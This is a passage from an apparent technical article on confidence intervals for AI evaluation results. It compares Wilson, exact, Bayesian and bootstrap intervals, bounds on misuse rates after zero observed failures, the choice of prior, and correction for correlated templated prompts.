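For this count, Wilson's interval and the uniform-prior interval are practically the same, but the exact interval is noticeably wider. The evaluator would need something like 4 successes in 14 attempts to get an exact interval about 50 percentage points wide, so having the coverage guarantee at that width requires about four more attempts.

SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both confidence intervals:

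```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=3, n=10)
print(result.proportion_ci(method="wilson"))  # 0.108 to 0.603
print(result.proportion_ci(method="exact"))   # 0.067 to 0.652
```

### Twenty items and a true rate of 1%

For independent items, nobody needs a simulation to find the coverage at a given true rate. The calculation goes through every possible count, checks whether the interval for that count contains the true rate, and adds up the probabilities of the counts for which it does. This code does it for the uniform-prior interval:

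```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binom

n, rate = 20, 0.01
coverage = 0
for s in range(n + 1):
    low, high = beta(1 + s, 1 + n - s).interval(0.95)
    if low <= rate <= high:
        coverage += binom.pmf(s, n, rate)
print(coverage)   # 0.818
```

Suppose that a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and that an evaluator tries 20 of them. The evaluator will see no compliance in 81.8% of tests, one case in 16.5%, and two or more in the remaining 1.7%. The intervals for the lowest counts are:

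| Compliances in 20 | Uniform prior | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | 1.17% to 23.8% | 0.89% to 23.6% | 0.13% to 24.9% |
| 2 | starts at 3.0% | starts at 2.8% | starts at 1.2% |

The uniform-prior interval contains 1% only if the model never complies, because after one compliance it starts just above 1%. Its coverage is therefore 81.8%. The other two intervals still start below 1% after one compliance, so they contain 1% in that case too, and their coverage is 98.3%.

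With 20 items, the same calculation gives the following coverage at other true rates. Coverage is the same for any two true rates that add up to 100%, such as 1% and 99%.

| True rate | Normal approximation | Uniform prior | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 81.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2% | 33.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.4% |
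| 10% | 87.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

At the rates in the table from 2% upwards, the uniform-prior and Wilson intervals have identical coverage. Below 2%, they differ. With 20 items, the lower limit of the equal-tailed uniform-prior interval is never below 0.12%, so its coverage is zero for true rates below that. The normal-approximation interval has the same defect over a much wider range of rates. Brown and colleagues point out that its coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1, however many trials there are.

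The equal tails cause this more than the prior does. An analyst can keep the uniform prior and report the highest-density interval, which is the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. With 20 items, this interval runs from 0% to 13.3% after no compliance, and it starts at about 0.3% after one compliance. Its coverage at a true rate of 1% is then 98.3%, the same as Wilson's. But its upper limit of 13.3% after no compliance is lower than the equal-tailed limit of 16.1%. A model with a true misuse rate of 15% will show no compliance in about 4% of such tests, and the evaluator will then report an interval entirely below the true rate. That error is more dangerous than overstating a rate of 1%.

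### Wilson's interval has dips too

The example of a 1% rate with 20 items happens to favor Wilson's interval. The interval for one compliance starts at 0.89%, so when the true rate is just below that, only the interval for no compliance contains it, and coverage is 83.7%. Coverage is under 90% for true rates between about 0.53% and 0.89%. For the uniform-prior interval, the corresponding low point in coverage is 78.9%, just below a true rate of 1.17%.

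Brown and colleagues call such dips near 0 and 1 "disturbing downward spikes" and propose modified versions of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals that remove them. They still recommend the ordinary versions for tests of up to 40 trials, and leave the choice between the two to taste. With 20 items and a true rate of 1%, the Jeffreys interval also has 98.3% coverage. For larger tests, where all the good methods give similar answers, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because its formula is the simplest. However, in a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that it is always longer than the other alternatives they compared.

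As the number of items grows, the dips in coverage move closer to a true rate of zero but don't disappear. Coverage at the low point nearest zero settles at about 83.8% for Wilson's interval and 78.5% for the uniform-prior one. For example, on a test of 100 harmful prompts, if a model's true rate of compliance is one in 500, coverage is 82% for the uniform-prior interval and 98% for Wilson's. At a true rate of one in 600, both intervals are in a dip, and Wilson's coverage is 85%.

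Nobody knows in advance whether the true rate is in one of these dips, so it is useful to average coverage over the range that matters. If true misuse rates are spread evenly between 0% and 5%, average coverage with 20 items is 90.7% for the uniform-prior interval, 94.6% for Wilson's and 99.0% for the exact one. This is probably the best argument for Wilson's interval in safety testing, because its average coverage is about right even in the range where most of its dips are.

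A good defense of the uniform prior is that coverage counts small and large misses equally. When a model with a true misuse rate of 1% complies once in 20 requests, the uniform-prior interval lies entirely above the true rate, but by less than a fifth of a percentage point. This miss doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants an upper bound on misuse. When the model never complies, the normal-approximation interval is 0% to 0%, which is too low by a full percentage point and implies no uncertainty.

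When the model almost always succeeds, the error is reversed, and the interval can end slightly below the true pass rate. This is less comforting if the test measures a dangerous capability, but a decision is unlikely to depend on whether the model succeeds in 98.8% or 99% of attempts.

### Simulations with true rates from 0 to 1

Bowyer and colleagues judge their methods by average coverage. Their main simulation used 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 items each, and for each test they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated this with five random seeds, and the results hardly changed.

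Wilson's interval, like the uniform-prior one, had close to the stated coverage at every test size, while the exact interval was too wide. With 100 items, the normal approximation had only 92.5% coverage, even though its formula used 1.96, the multiplier meant to give 95%. An analyst who wanted only 92.5% coverage would use 1.78 instead and expect a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the uniform-prior one for a single pass rate.

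Wilson's interval did well in this simulation, and this is evidence in its favor because its derivation does not assume that true rates are uniformly distributed. The uniform-prior interval was certain to do well, because its average coverage is guaranteed when the true rates follow its prior. For that interval, the tests in which the true rates did not follow the prior matter more.

Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates from more concentrated distributions, but they also fixed the true rate at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and simulated 3,000 tests for each. Fixing the rate applies the rate-by-rate standard, and they acknowledge that it is a more frequentist approach. They report that the intervals behaved much as they had with the concentrated distributions, where the uniform-prior intervals were too wide on small tests.

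Exact calculation gives a more mixed picture. These are the coverage figures for the uniform-prior interval at the three fixed rates with the two smallest test sizes:

| True rate | 3 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 91.4% |

When the true rate is 50% or 80%, the Bayesian intervals are wider than necessary. When it is 95%, they contain the true rate too rarely on small test sets, though coverage rises to 93.9% with 30 items and 96.6% with 100. Wilson's interval has the same coverage as the Bayesian one at this rate with 3 and 10 items. The normal approximation does far worse, with 13.5% coverage for 3 items and 40% for 10, so the claim that the Bayesian interval is better than the normal approximation holds.

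But the fixed rates go no higher than 95% and no lower than 5%, and the uniform-prior interval does worst outside that range. The tests support the method for capability benchmarks with middling scores but provide little evidence about how it performs for misuse rates near zero.

### Simulations at extreme rates and on real evaluation data

Arawjo covered more of that range, simulating tests at twelve fixed pass rates: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%. More than half of these are within ten points of 0% or 100%, so the averages depend heavily on how the intervals perform near the ends. He ran 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of pass rate and test size.

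He also reports the lowest coverage in any combination, because average coverage can be good even when coverage in one combination is poor. His summary measure, the interval score, is the width of the interval plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it misses the true rate. A lower score is better.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width, in points | Interval score | Coverage on real data |
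|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 0.436 | 91.0% |
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 0.441 | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 0.244 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 0.239 | 95.6% |
| Uniform prior (probably) | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 0.245 | 95.9% |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 0.248 | 97.5% |

The fifth row, which Arawjo labels "bayes_indep", is very probably the uniform-prior interval. An exact calculation for that interval at his twelve pass rates gives an average coverage of 96.7% with 15 items, which matches his figure. The row's lowest coverage, 81.0%, is also close to the 81.7% that the interval should have with ten items and a true rate of 2%.

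If that identification is right, the row illustrates the dispute well. The uniform-prior interval nearly matches Wilson's on average coverage and interval score, but its lowest coverage is almost ten percentage points lower. The interval score penalizes the misses only lightly because they are small. After one success in ten, for example, the interval starts at 2.3%, just above the true rate of 2%.

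For the tests on real data, he drew small random samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the average over the full set as the true rate. The results came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection and from his own runs of six models on nine benchmarks. On the pass-or-fail results, the intervals from the four better methods all contained the true rate at least 95.6% of the time. Their interval scores were almost the same (0.285 for Wilson and for the row that is probably the uniform-prior method, 0.289 for Jeffreys and 0.294 for exact). He acknowledges that a benchmark average may be a poor guide to how well a model performs. The tests check whether a small sample can recover the result of a larger one.

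Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for pass rates at any sample size. The figures would also support the Jeffreys interval, which scored slightly better on the synthetic data. He chose Wilson's partly for consistency, because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and he prefers to keep his software frequentist.

### Why the bootstrap fails on small tests

The bootstrap is popular because it works for almost any measure and seems to make few assumptions. The analyst draws many new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and computes the rate in each. The percentile bootstrap interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those rates.

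The percentile bootstrap fails on small pass-or-fail tests for much the same reason as the normal approximation: it treats the observed rate as the true rate. If a model complies with none of 50 harmful prompts, every resample also contains no compliances, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 0% to 60%, which includes zero even though the true rate can't be zero after three successes.

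The lowest simulated coverage in Arawjo's table, 16.6%, fits this explanation. With ten items and a true rate of 2%, only 18% of tests have at least one success, and the other 82% give a zero-width interval. Coverage of 16.6% is therefore about what one would expect, allowing for chance.

The bootstrap improves as the test grows, but slowly:

| Items | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
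| 15 | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% |

Arawjo tried four more elaborate versions on the same synthetic pass rates, and their average coverage was still too low, ranging from 74.5% to 84.9%. Another common remedy for small samples, replacing 1.96 in the normal-approximation formula with the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, gave 83.7%. A larger multiplier does not widen the interval when the estimated standard error is zero.

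Bowyer and colleagues had already found that bootstrap intervals had poor coverage even with 10,000 resamples each, so a shortage of resamples doesn't explain the problem. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. This advice is easy to follow for single pass rates, since Wilson's interval needs only a short formula.

### How much the worst case should count

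When intervals perform similarly, Arawjo sometimes chooses between them by their lowest coverage. For the difference in pass rates between two models that answer the same items, a version of May and Johnson's interval has the best combination of width and average coverage. But its coverage fell as low as 80% in his simulations, which he considers unacceptable. He instead recommends Bonett and Price's interval, which is wider but whose coverage never fell below 91.7% on the synthetic data. Coverage for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues fell to 89.0%. That method also took about 80 times as long to compute, but this hardly matters because it still took only five thousandths of a second.

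By that standard, the equal-tailed uniform-prior interval is a doubtful choice for a single rate near 0% or 100%. But a strict worst-case standard also favors the exact interval over Wilson's. The exact interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's in Arawjo's simulations, so matching Wilson's width would take roughly 20% more items.

The choice of interval depends on its purpose. A developer who has promised a regulator at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate is, needs the exact interval, because it is the only one of these methods that guarantees this. For an ordinary report of a pass or refusal rate, Wilson's interval is a better default. The uniform-prior interval does equally well when the rate is not extreme, and its posterior also gives the probability that one model is better than another, which the other two methods do not.

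## How far the prior decides the answer when no failure is seen

Suppose again that a model receives 50 harmful prompts and complies with none. An upper limit on its misuse rate is almost the same with a uniform prior as with no prior. But a point estimate of the rate, or a forecast for the first thousand requests after release, depends mostly on the analyst's prior.

### An upper bound from a clean test

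If the true misuse rate is θ, the chance of no compliance in n independent prompts is (1 − θ)^n. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

exact bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 prompts this is 5.8%. A model with any higher rate would comply at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

Under the uniform prior, the posterior after n clean prompts has density (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n, and the share of it above a rate x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting that share to 5% gives

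uniform-prior bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

which is 5.7% for 50 prompts. For this purpose, the uniform prior is worth exactly one extra clean prompt.

Medical researchers use a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. For 0 failures in 50, it gives a bound of 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 reminder to surgeons, recommends the rule to anyone who might call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed a patient. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) treat agreement with the rule as a point in favour of the uniform prior. Among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner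 agree with it.

A one-sided interval, here 0% to 5.7%, leaves out only high rates, so it includes zero, which the equal-tailed interval excludes. Any compliance would raise the upper bound, so the interval always contains a true rate below 5.7%. A model with a true rate just above 5.7% complies with none of the 50 prompts in 5.3% of tests, so the interval misses its rate slightly more often than the 5% that a strict guarantee allows.

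The evaluator should choose the one-sided form before the test. Someone who plans an exact two-sided interval and switches to the one-sided form only after seeing no failures could miss the true rate in up to 7.5% of tests, because the switch adds misses at one end without removing any at the other.

To claim a compliance rate below 1%, an evaluator needs 298 prompts with no compliance under the uniform prior and 299 with the exact method. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the model complies once, the exact method needs 473 prompts to support the 1% claim.

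### Estimates and forecasts

Seeing no failures in 50 prompts can rule out high failure rates but can't distinguish between low ones. A model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 will refuse all 50 prompts 95% of the time, and a model that complies with one in 10,000 will do so 99.5% of the time. These probabilities are so close that the result barely changes the relative weight the prior gave the two rates.

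With 0 compliances in 50, the observed rate is 0%, the add-one estimate is 1.9%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. With 10 compliances in 50, the three estimates would be 20%, 21.2% and 20.6%, and the choice among them would hardly matter.

Forecasts are more sensitive still. Before any test, the uniform prior makes every possible count equally likely, so no compliance in n prompts has probability 1/(n + 1), and no compliance in n + k prompts has probability 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the probability for the longer run by the probability for the shorter one gives the chance that the next k prompts are clean after n clean ones:

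P(next k clean) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

After 50 refusals in 50 harmful requests, a uniform prior gives a 4.9% chance (51/1,051) that the model will refuse all of the next 1,000 requests of the same kind, and so a 95% chance that it will comply with at least one. The chance that it will refuse every request is at least 95% only for the next two requests.

Aircraft makers have the same problem, because an aircraft type makes far fewer test flights before certification than it will eventually make in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that certification initially needs confidence only for a short period, say six months with a small fleet. If that period passes without failure, it supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. A developer could release a model in stages in the same way, as long as someone checks for misuse at each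 stage. Under the uniform prior, 5,000 clean requests would support 95% confidence that the next 263 will all be clean.

The rule of three is a poor forecast. Tuyl and colleagues point out that it limits the expected number of events, while the actual number varies around the expected one. People have nevertheless used it to predict that if no event occurred in n trials, at most three will occur in the next n. After 50 clean prompts, the uniform prior gives a 5.6% chance of more than three compliances in the next 50. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" instead.

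### Is a uniform prior plausible for rare events?

The uniform prior, not the 50 refusals, makes the chance of misuse in the next thousand requests as high as 95%, though that figure may be right for some models. Before the test, the prior gives only a 1% chance that the misuse rate is below 1%. Even after 50 refusals, it leaves just a 5% chance that the rate is below one in 1,000.

In 1847, as Wagenmakers and colleagues recount, Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 confirming cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all conforming. He called such probabilities minima, which other knowledge could raise.

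*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using that other knowledge. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most events that nobody has yet observed. The paper also rejects the idea that such priors are objective. Any Beta(a, a) prior with a between 0 and 1 can plausibly be said to express ignorance, but with 0 failures in 50 trials, the upper bounds from these priors range from 5.7% down to almost zero.

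One example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 1.5 patients per 1,000 (0.15%), and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate. Using a prior with a mean equal to the old agent's rate and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75% lowers the bound to 0.11%.

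Much of that improvement comes from the fitted prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), putting about two-thirds of its weight on rates below one in a million, which nobody would choose on purpose. Its mean matches the old agent's failure rate only because a small share of the weight lies at much higher rates. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) reports that intervals from a similar prior contained the true rate of one in 1,000 only about 10% of the time, even though the prior's mean was exactly that rate. It proposes choosing the prior by its density at the expected rate instead of by its mean.

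The same problem arises with harmful prompts. Suppose a developer's previous model complied with 2% of similar prompts. A Beta(1, 49) prior has that mean and gives an upper bound of 3.0% if the new model complies with 0 of 50 prompts. Compared with the uniform prior, it adds the equivalent of 48 refusals that the new model never gave. A Beta(0.1, 4.9) prior has the same mean but gives an upper bound of 1.1%, although it looks more cautious because, on the usual reading, it has only a tenth of the weight. The bound is lower because this prior starts with a 49% chance that the rate is below one in 10,000.

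### A prior that allows for zero

Another way to allow for very safe models is to give a failure rate of exactly zero its own prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the idea to work by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys between 1919 and 1923. J. B. S. Haldane turned it into a definite prior in 1932. The simplest version puts half the prior probability at zero and spreads the other half uniformly. Tuyl and his co-authors, who favour the uniform prior, also take up such a point mass in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024).

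A clean test of n prompts is certain if the true failure rate is zero, but has a probability of only 1/(n + 1) under the uniform half of the prior. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds on a zero rate by n + 1. After 50 clean prompts, the odds are 51 to 1, a probability of 98%.

But then more than 95% of the posterior is at zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Valid Bayesian reasoning thus gives the same zero-width interval that discredited the normal approximation, and 18 clean prompts are enough to produce it. Even odds on a rate of exactly zero are also hard to justify. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a harmful reply can be extremely unlikely without being impossible. A smaller point mass at zero is easier to defend as a stand-in for rates too low to matter.

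Here is what each prior gives for the same 0 of 50:

| Prior | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of misuse in next 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9% | 5.7% | 95% |
| Jeffreys | 1.0% | 3.8% | 78% |
| Earlier model, Beta(1, 49) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 91% |
| Earlier model, Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 26% |
| 10% at zero, the rest uniform | 0.3% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 50% at zero, the rest uniform | 0.04% | 0% | 2% |

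### The charge of unproven optimism

For the same results on the 50 prompts, every alternative in the table makes the model look safer than the uniform prior does. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior as a default, partly because reliable information for a more specific prior is usually missing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the add-one estimate for failure rates, says the approach is common in safety work, and calls the prior generally conservative because its mean is one half.

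Even the Jeffreys prior, which isn't meant to express confidence in the model, can be criticized for influencing the answer too much. With this prior, 191 prompts without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. After 50 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3.8%, but a model with a true failure rate just above that would pass all 50 prompts 15% of the time, three times as often as a 95% bound should allow. Brown and colleagues recommended the Jeffreys interval for small samples, but they were judging two-sided intervals, so their recommendation doesn't carry over to this one-sided bound.

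Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a stricter method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that the software has no faults, and then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that choosing any particular family of curves for the prior is questionable when the data contain few or no failures.

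Applied to the harmful prompts, the method shows how much the last row of the table depends on the uniform half of its prior. The method keeps the 50% chance of a zero rate but puts the other half on the rate that most raises the chance of misuse in the next 1,000 requests. That rate is about 0.36%, low enough that 50 prompts would probably show no failures but high enough that 1,000 requests would probably include one. The chance of misuse then rises from 2% to 44%.

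Some priors require even more failure-free uses than the uniform prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the claim that a program's next 46 uses will all succeed with 99% probability. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 uses without failure are enough to support this claim, as the formula for the next k prompts confirms. They then fix only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure rate, and allow any distribution within each range. In one version, the requirement rises to 46,861 uses without failure.

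*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that no prior is cautious for every purpose. For example, the worst-case prior for the next 1,000 requests allows no rate above 0.36%, so it gives far more optimistic upper bounds than the uniform prior.

Winkler and two colleagues describe a screening programme in which the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives, was the newborn daughter of one of them. Her estimated chance of having the disease was about 2% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, and about 5% using a prior based on expert advice. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disease look less likely.

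They conclude that analysts should be candid instead of conservative and report the whole posterior. That is good advice for a developer making an internal decision, who may know a great deal about earlier models. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods for carrying over such knowledge, which use a vehicle's record from before a software change and assume that the change was an improvement. For a new language model, that assumption is often what the test is supposed to check. An outside reader can't easily verify it, so a published misuse rate should come with the exact or uniform-prior bound, with any result from a more optimistic prior beside it.

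### The averaging trap

The uniform prior can also be far too pessimistic if the analyst applies it to each category separately. Suppose a test has 20 categories of harm with five prompts each, and the model never complies. The add-one estimate for each category is 1/7, so the average of the 20 estimates is 14%. If the analyst pools the prompts first, the model has complied with 0 of 100, and the estimate is 1/102, or 1%.

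Averaging across categories adds one imaginary compliance per category, for a total of 20, when none were observed. A uniform prior may represent ignorance about a single category, but 20 separate uniform priors together imply near certainty that the average rate is close to 50%. The prior chance that the average is below 10% is less than one in a trillion.

A hundred clean prompts can't overcome that. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 9% to 20%, yet a model with a 9% misuse rate in every category would pass all 100 prompts only once in about 12,500 tests. With the Jeffreys prior, the average is still 8%.

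Bowyer and colleagues recommend treating the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately. That makes sense for reporting on each sub-task, but for a claim about the overall rate, the analyst should add the prior's imaginary results once, to the pooled count, not once per sub-task. The exact upper bound for 0 failures in 100 prompts is 3.0%, and if the prompts are independent, it holds for the average failure rate even when the categories differ. For any given average, a test with no failures is most likely when all the categories have the same rate, so differences between them only make the bound more conservative.

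Pooled results are weak evidence about any single category, however. If the model complied with 30% of requests in one category, it would still score 0 of 5 there in 17% of tests. With a uniform prior, the upper bound from that category's data alone is 39%.

### How published results report a zero

An evaluator can report a zero count properly in one sentence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does so in a test of whether an automated evaluation method would accept noise as a stable signal. It found 0 false acceptances in 20 components and gave a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9%, which it compared with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. It also says that the result doesn't mean the method has no false positives. These are errors by an evaluation method, not misuse, but a report on harmful prompts could use the same wording.

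Disclosures about frontier models rarely give the counts needed for such a sentence. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, is probably the only exception among the nine disclosures Kaur reviewed. Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from those counts.

Kaur calculates that no harmful replies to AdvBench's 520 prompts would give a one-sided upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on a model's rate of harmful replies. That is useful evidence about common kinds of misuse. But a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful replies 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound instead of just stating that they observed no harm.

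Kaur also proposes reporting how much more likely a result is under one misuse rate than under another, so that readers can apply their own prior. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so a reader who thought the two rates equally plausible should then favour the lower one by 14 to 1. With 50 prompts, the factor is only 1.3. For rates of one in 20,000 and one in 10,000, even 520 clean prompts give a factor of just 1.03, which barely changes the reader's opinion.

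## Items that resemble one another

All the intervals so far treat the 50 harmful prompts as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the evaluator wrote 10 templates, such as a role-play scene or a claim to be a safety researcher, and filled each one with five similar requests. A model that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the other four, so each of those four results adds less information than the first.

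Similarity among items can affect the width of an interval far more than the choice of formula. If a model complies with 15 of 50 prompts, the normal-approximation and Wilson intervals are both about 25 percentage points wide, and the exact interval is about 27. If results for prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the interval should be about 44 points wide.

### What the single-rate model takes for granted

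Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out when it makes sense to treat results as tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. Results are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability, so that any two sequences with the same number of successes and failures are equally likely. De Finetti's theorem says that if this holds for sequences of any length, the probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a rate θ from some distribution and then tossed a coin with that bias each time:

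P(sequence) = average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s) over that distribution

The distribution of the underlying pass or refusal rate is the prior, and a uniform prior is one choice. An analyst who accepts that the items are exchangeable therefore gets the binomial model but must also choose a prior.

Prompts that share templates are not all exchangeable with one another. Suppose the model complies with five of the 50 prompts. Under exchangeability, a given set of five prompts from one template is as likely to be those five as a given set from five different templates. Anyone who knows which prompts share a template will consider the first much more likely. The five prompts within a template can still reasonably be treated as exchangeable with one another, and so can the ten templates. Applying the theorem at both levels yields a model in which each template has its own rate, drawn from a common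 distribution.

Results become dependent when the evaluator chooses a template and then takes several prompts from it. Prompts drawn one at a time, at random, from a large pool give independent results, even if many look alike. For this reason, Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises grouping results by the unit the evaluator selected at random, such as a passage of text with several questions about it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the same principle.

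### What a cluster is worth

Let each template have m prompts, and let r be the correlation between two results from the same template. Each result has variance v = θ(1 − θ), and two results from the same template have covariance rv. The number of successes in a template therefore has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Different templates are independent, so their variances add. Across n prompts, the observed rate has variance

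(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, a term that *GYROval* credits to Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With five prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what the usual formula gives, so the 50 prompts carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The true standard error is √3, or about 1.73, times the usual one. A nominal 95% interval of ±1.96 usual standard errors is therefore only ±1.13 true ones, which gives about 74% coverage under a normal curve.

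A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for reworded prompts. At that correlation, if the true rate of compliance with misuse prompts is 10%, a model that complies with one prompt has a 55% chance of complying with another from the same template. In general, that chance is θ + r(1 − θ), where θ is the true compliance rate and r is the correlation.

| Correlation within a template | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
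|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 36 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 25 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 62% |

The coverage figures are approximate because they rely on the normal curve. The last row is simple enough to check exactly at a true rate of 30%. In that row, the model complies with all or none of the prompts in each template, and Wilson's interval contains 30% only if two, three or four of the ten templates succeed. This happens in 70% of tests, slightly above the table's 62% but still far below 95%.

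When templates differ in size, using the average size for m understates the inflation. Replacing m with the sum of the squared sizes divided by n corrects this. With five templates of eight prompts each and five of two, that value is 340/50 = 6.8, and the inflation at a correlation of 0.5 is 3.9, compared with 3 using the average size of 5.

Writing more variants of the same templates helps very little. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies people's ratings of model answers, rearranges the variance formula to find how many items from a single cluster are worth n₀ independent ones:

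n₀(1 − r) / (1 − n₀r)

As the number of variants per template (n₀) grows, the effective sample size per template approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. At a correlation of 0.5, 19 variants of one template provide as much information as 1.9 independent prompts, and no number of variants provides as much as two. Expanding a set of ten templates from 50 prompts to 500 would raise the effective sample size only from 16.7 to 19.6. Spreading the original 50 prompts evenly over 25 templates would raise it to 33.

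### Clustered standard errors

The formula above requires a value for r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that picks up the correlation directly from the results. For each cluster, the analyst adds up the differences between its results and the overall observed rate p, then squares the total:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of [Σ over items in the cluster of (result − p)]²

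Squaring the total produces the squares of single differences, which give the ordinary variance, and the products of two different items' differences, which measure how far results in a cluster agree. If they agree no more than chance would produce, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error remains, while if they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation.

Suppose the 15 compliances are spread over the ten templates as 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. At the overall rate of 30%, each template would have 1.5. The squared differences from 1.5 sum to 30.5, so the standard error is √30.5/50, or 11.0 percentage points, compared with 6.5 from the usual formula. The interval widens from 17%–43% to 8%–52%.

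Miller also defends the normal approximation in general, and the defence is strong for large test sets. With 300 passes in 1,000 independent items, the normal-approximation interval is 27.2% to 32.8% and Wilson's is 27.2% to 32.9%, so switching gains nothing. The normal approximation also works for scores with partial credit, which Wilson's formula doesn't cover, and a small change adapts it to clusters or to two models that answer the same questions. In a sample calculation, Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

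On sets of that size, clustering is the bigger source of error. In results from Anthropic's models, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the usual ones on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each math problem in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller therefore thinks the reading-comprehension intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

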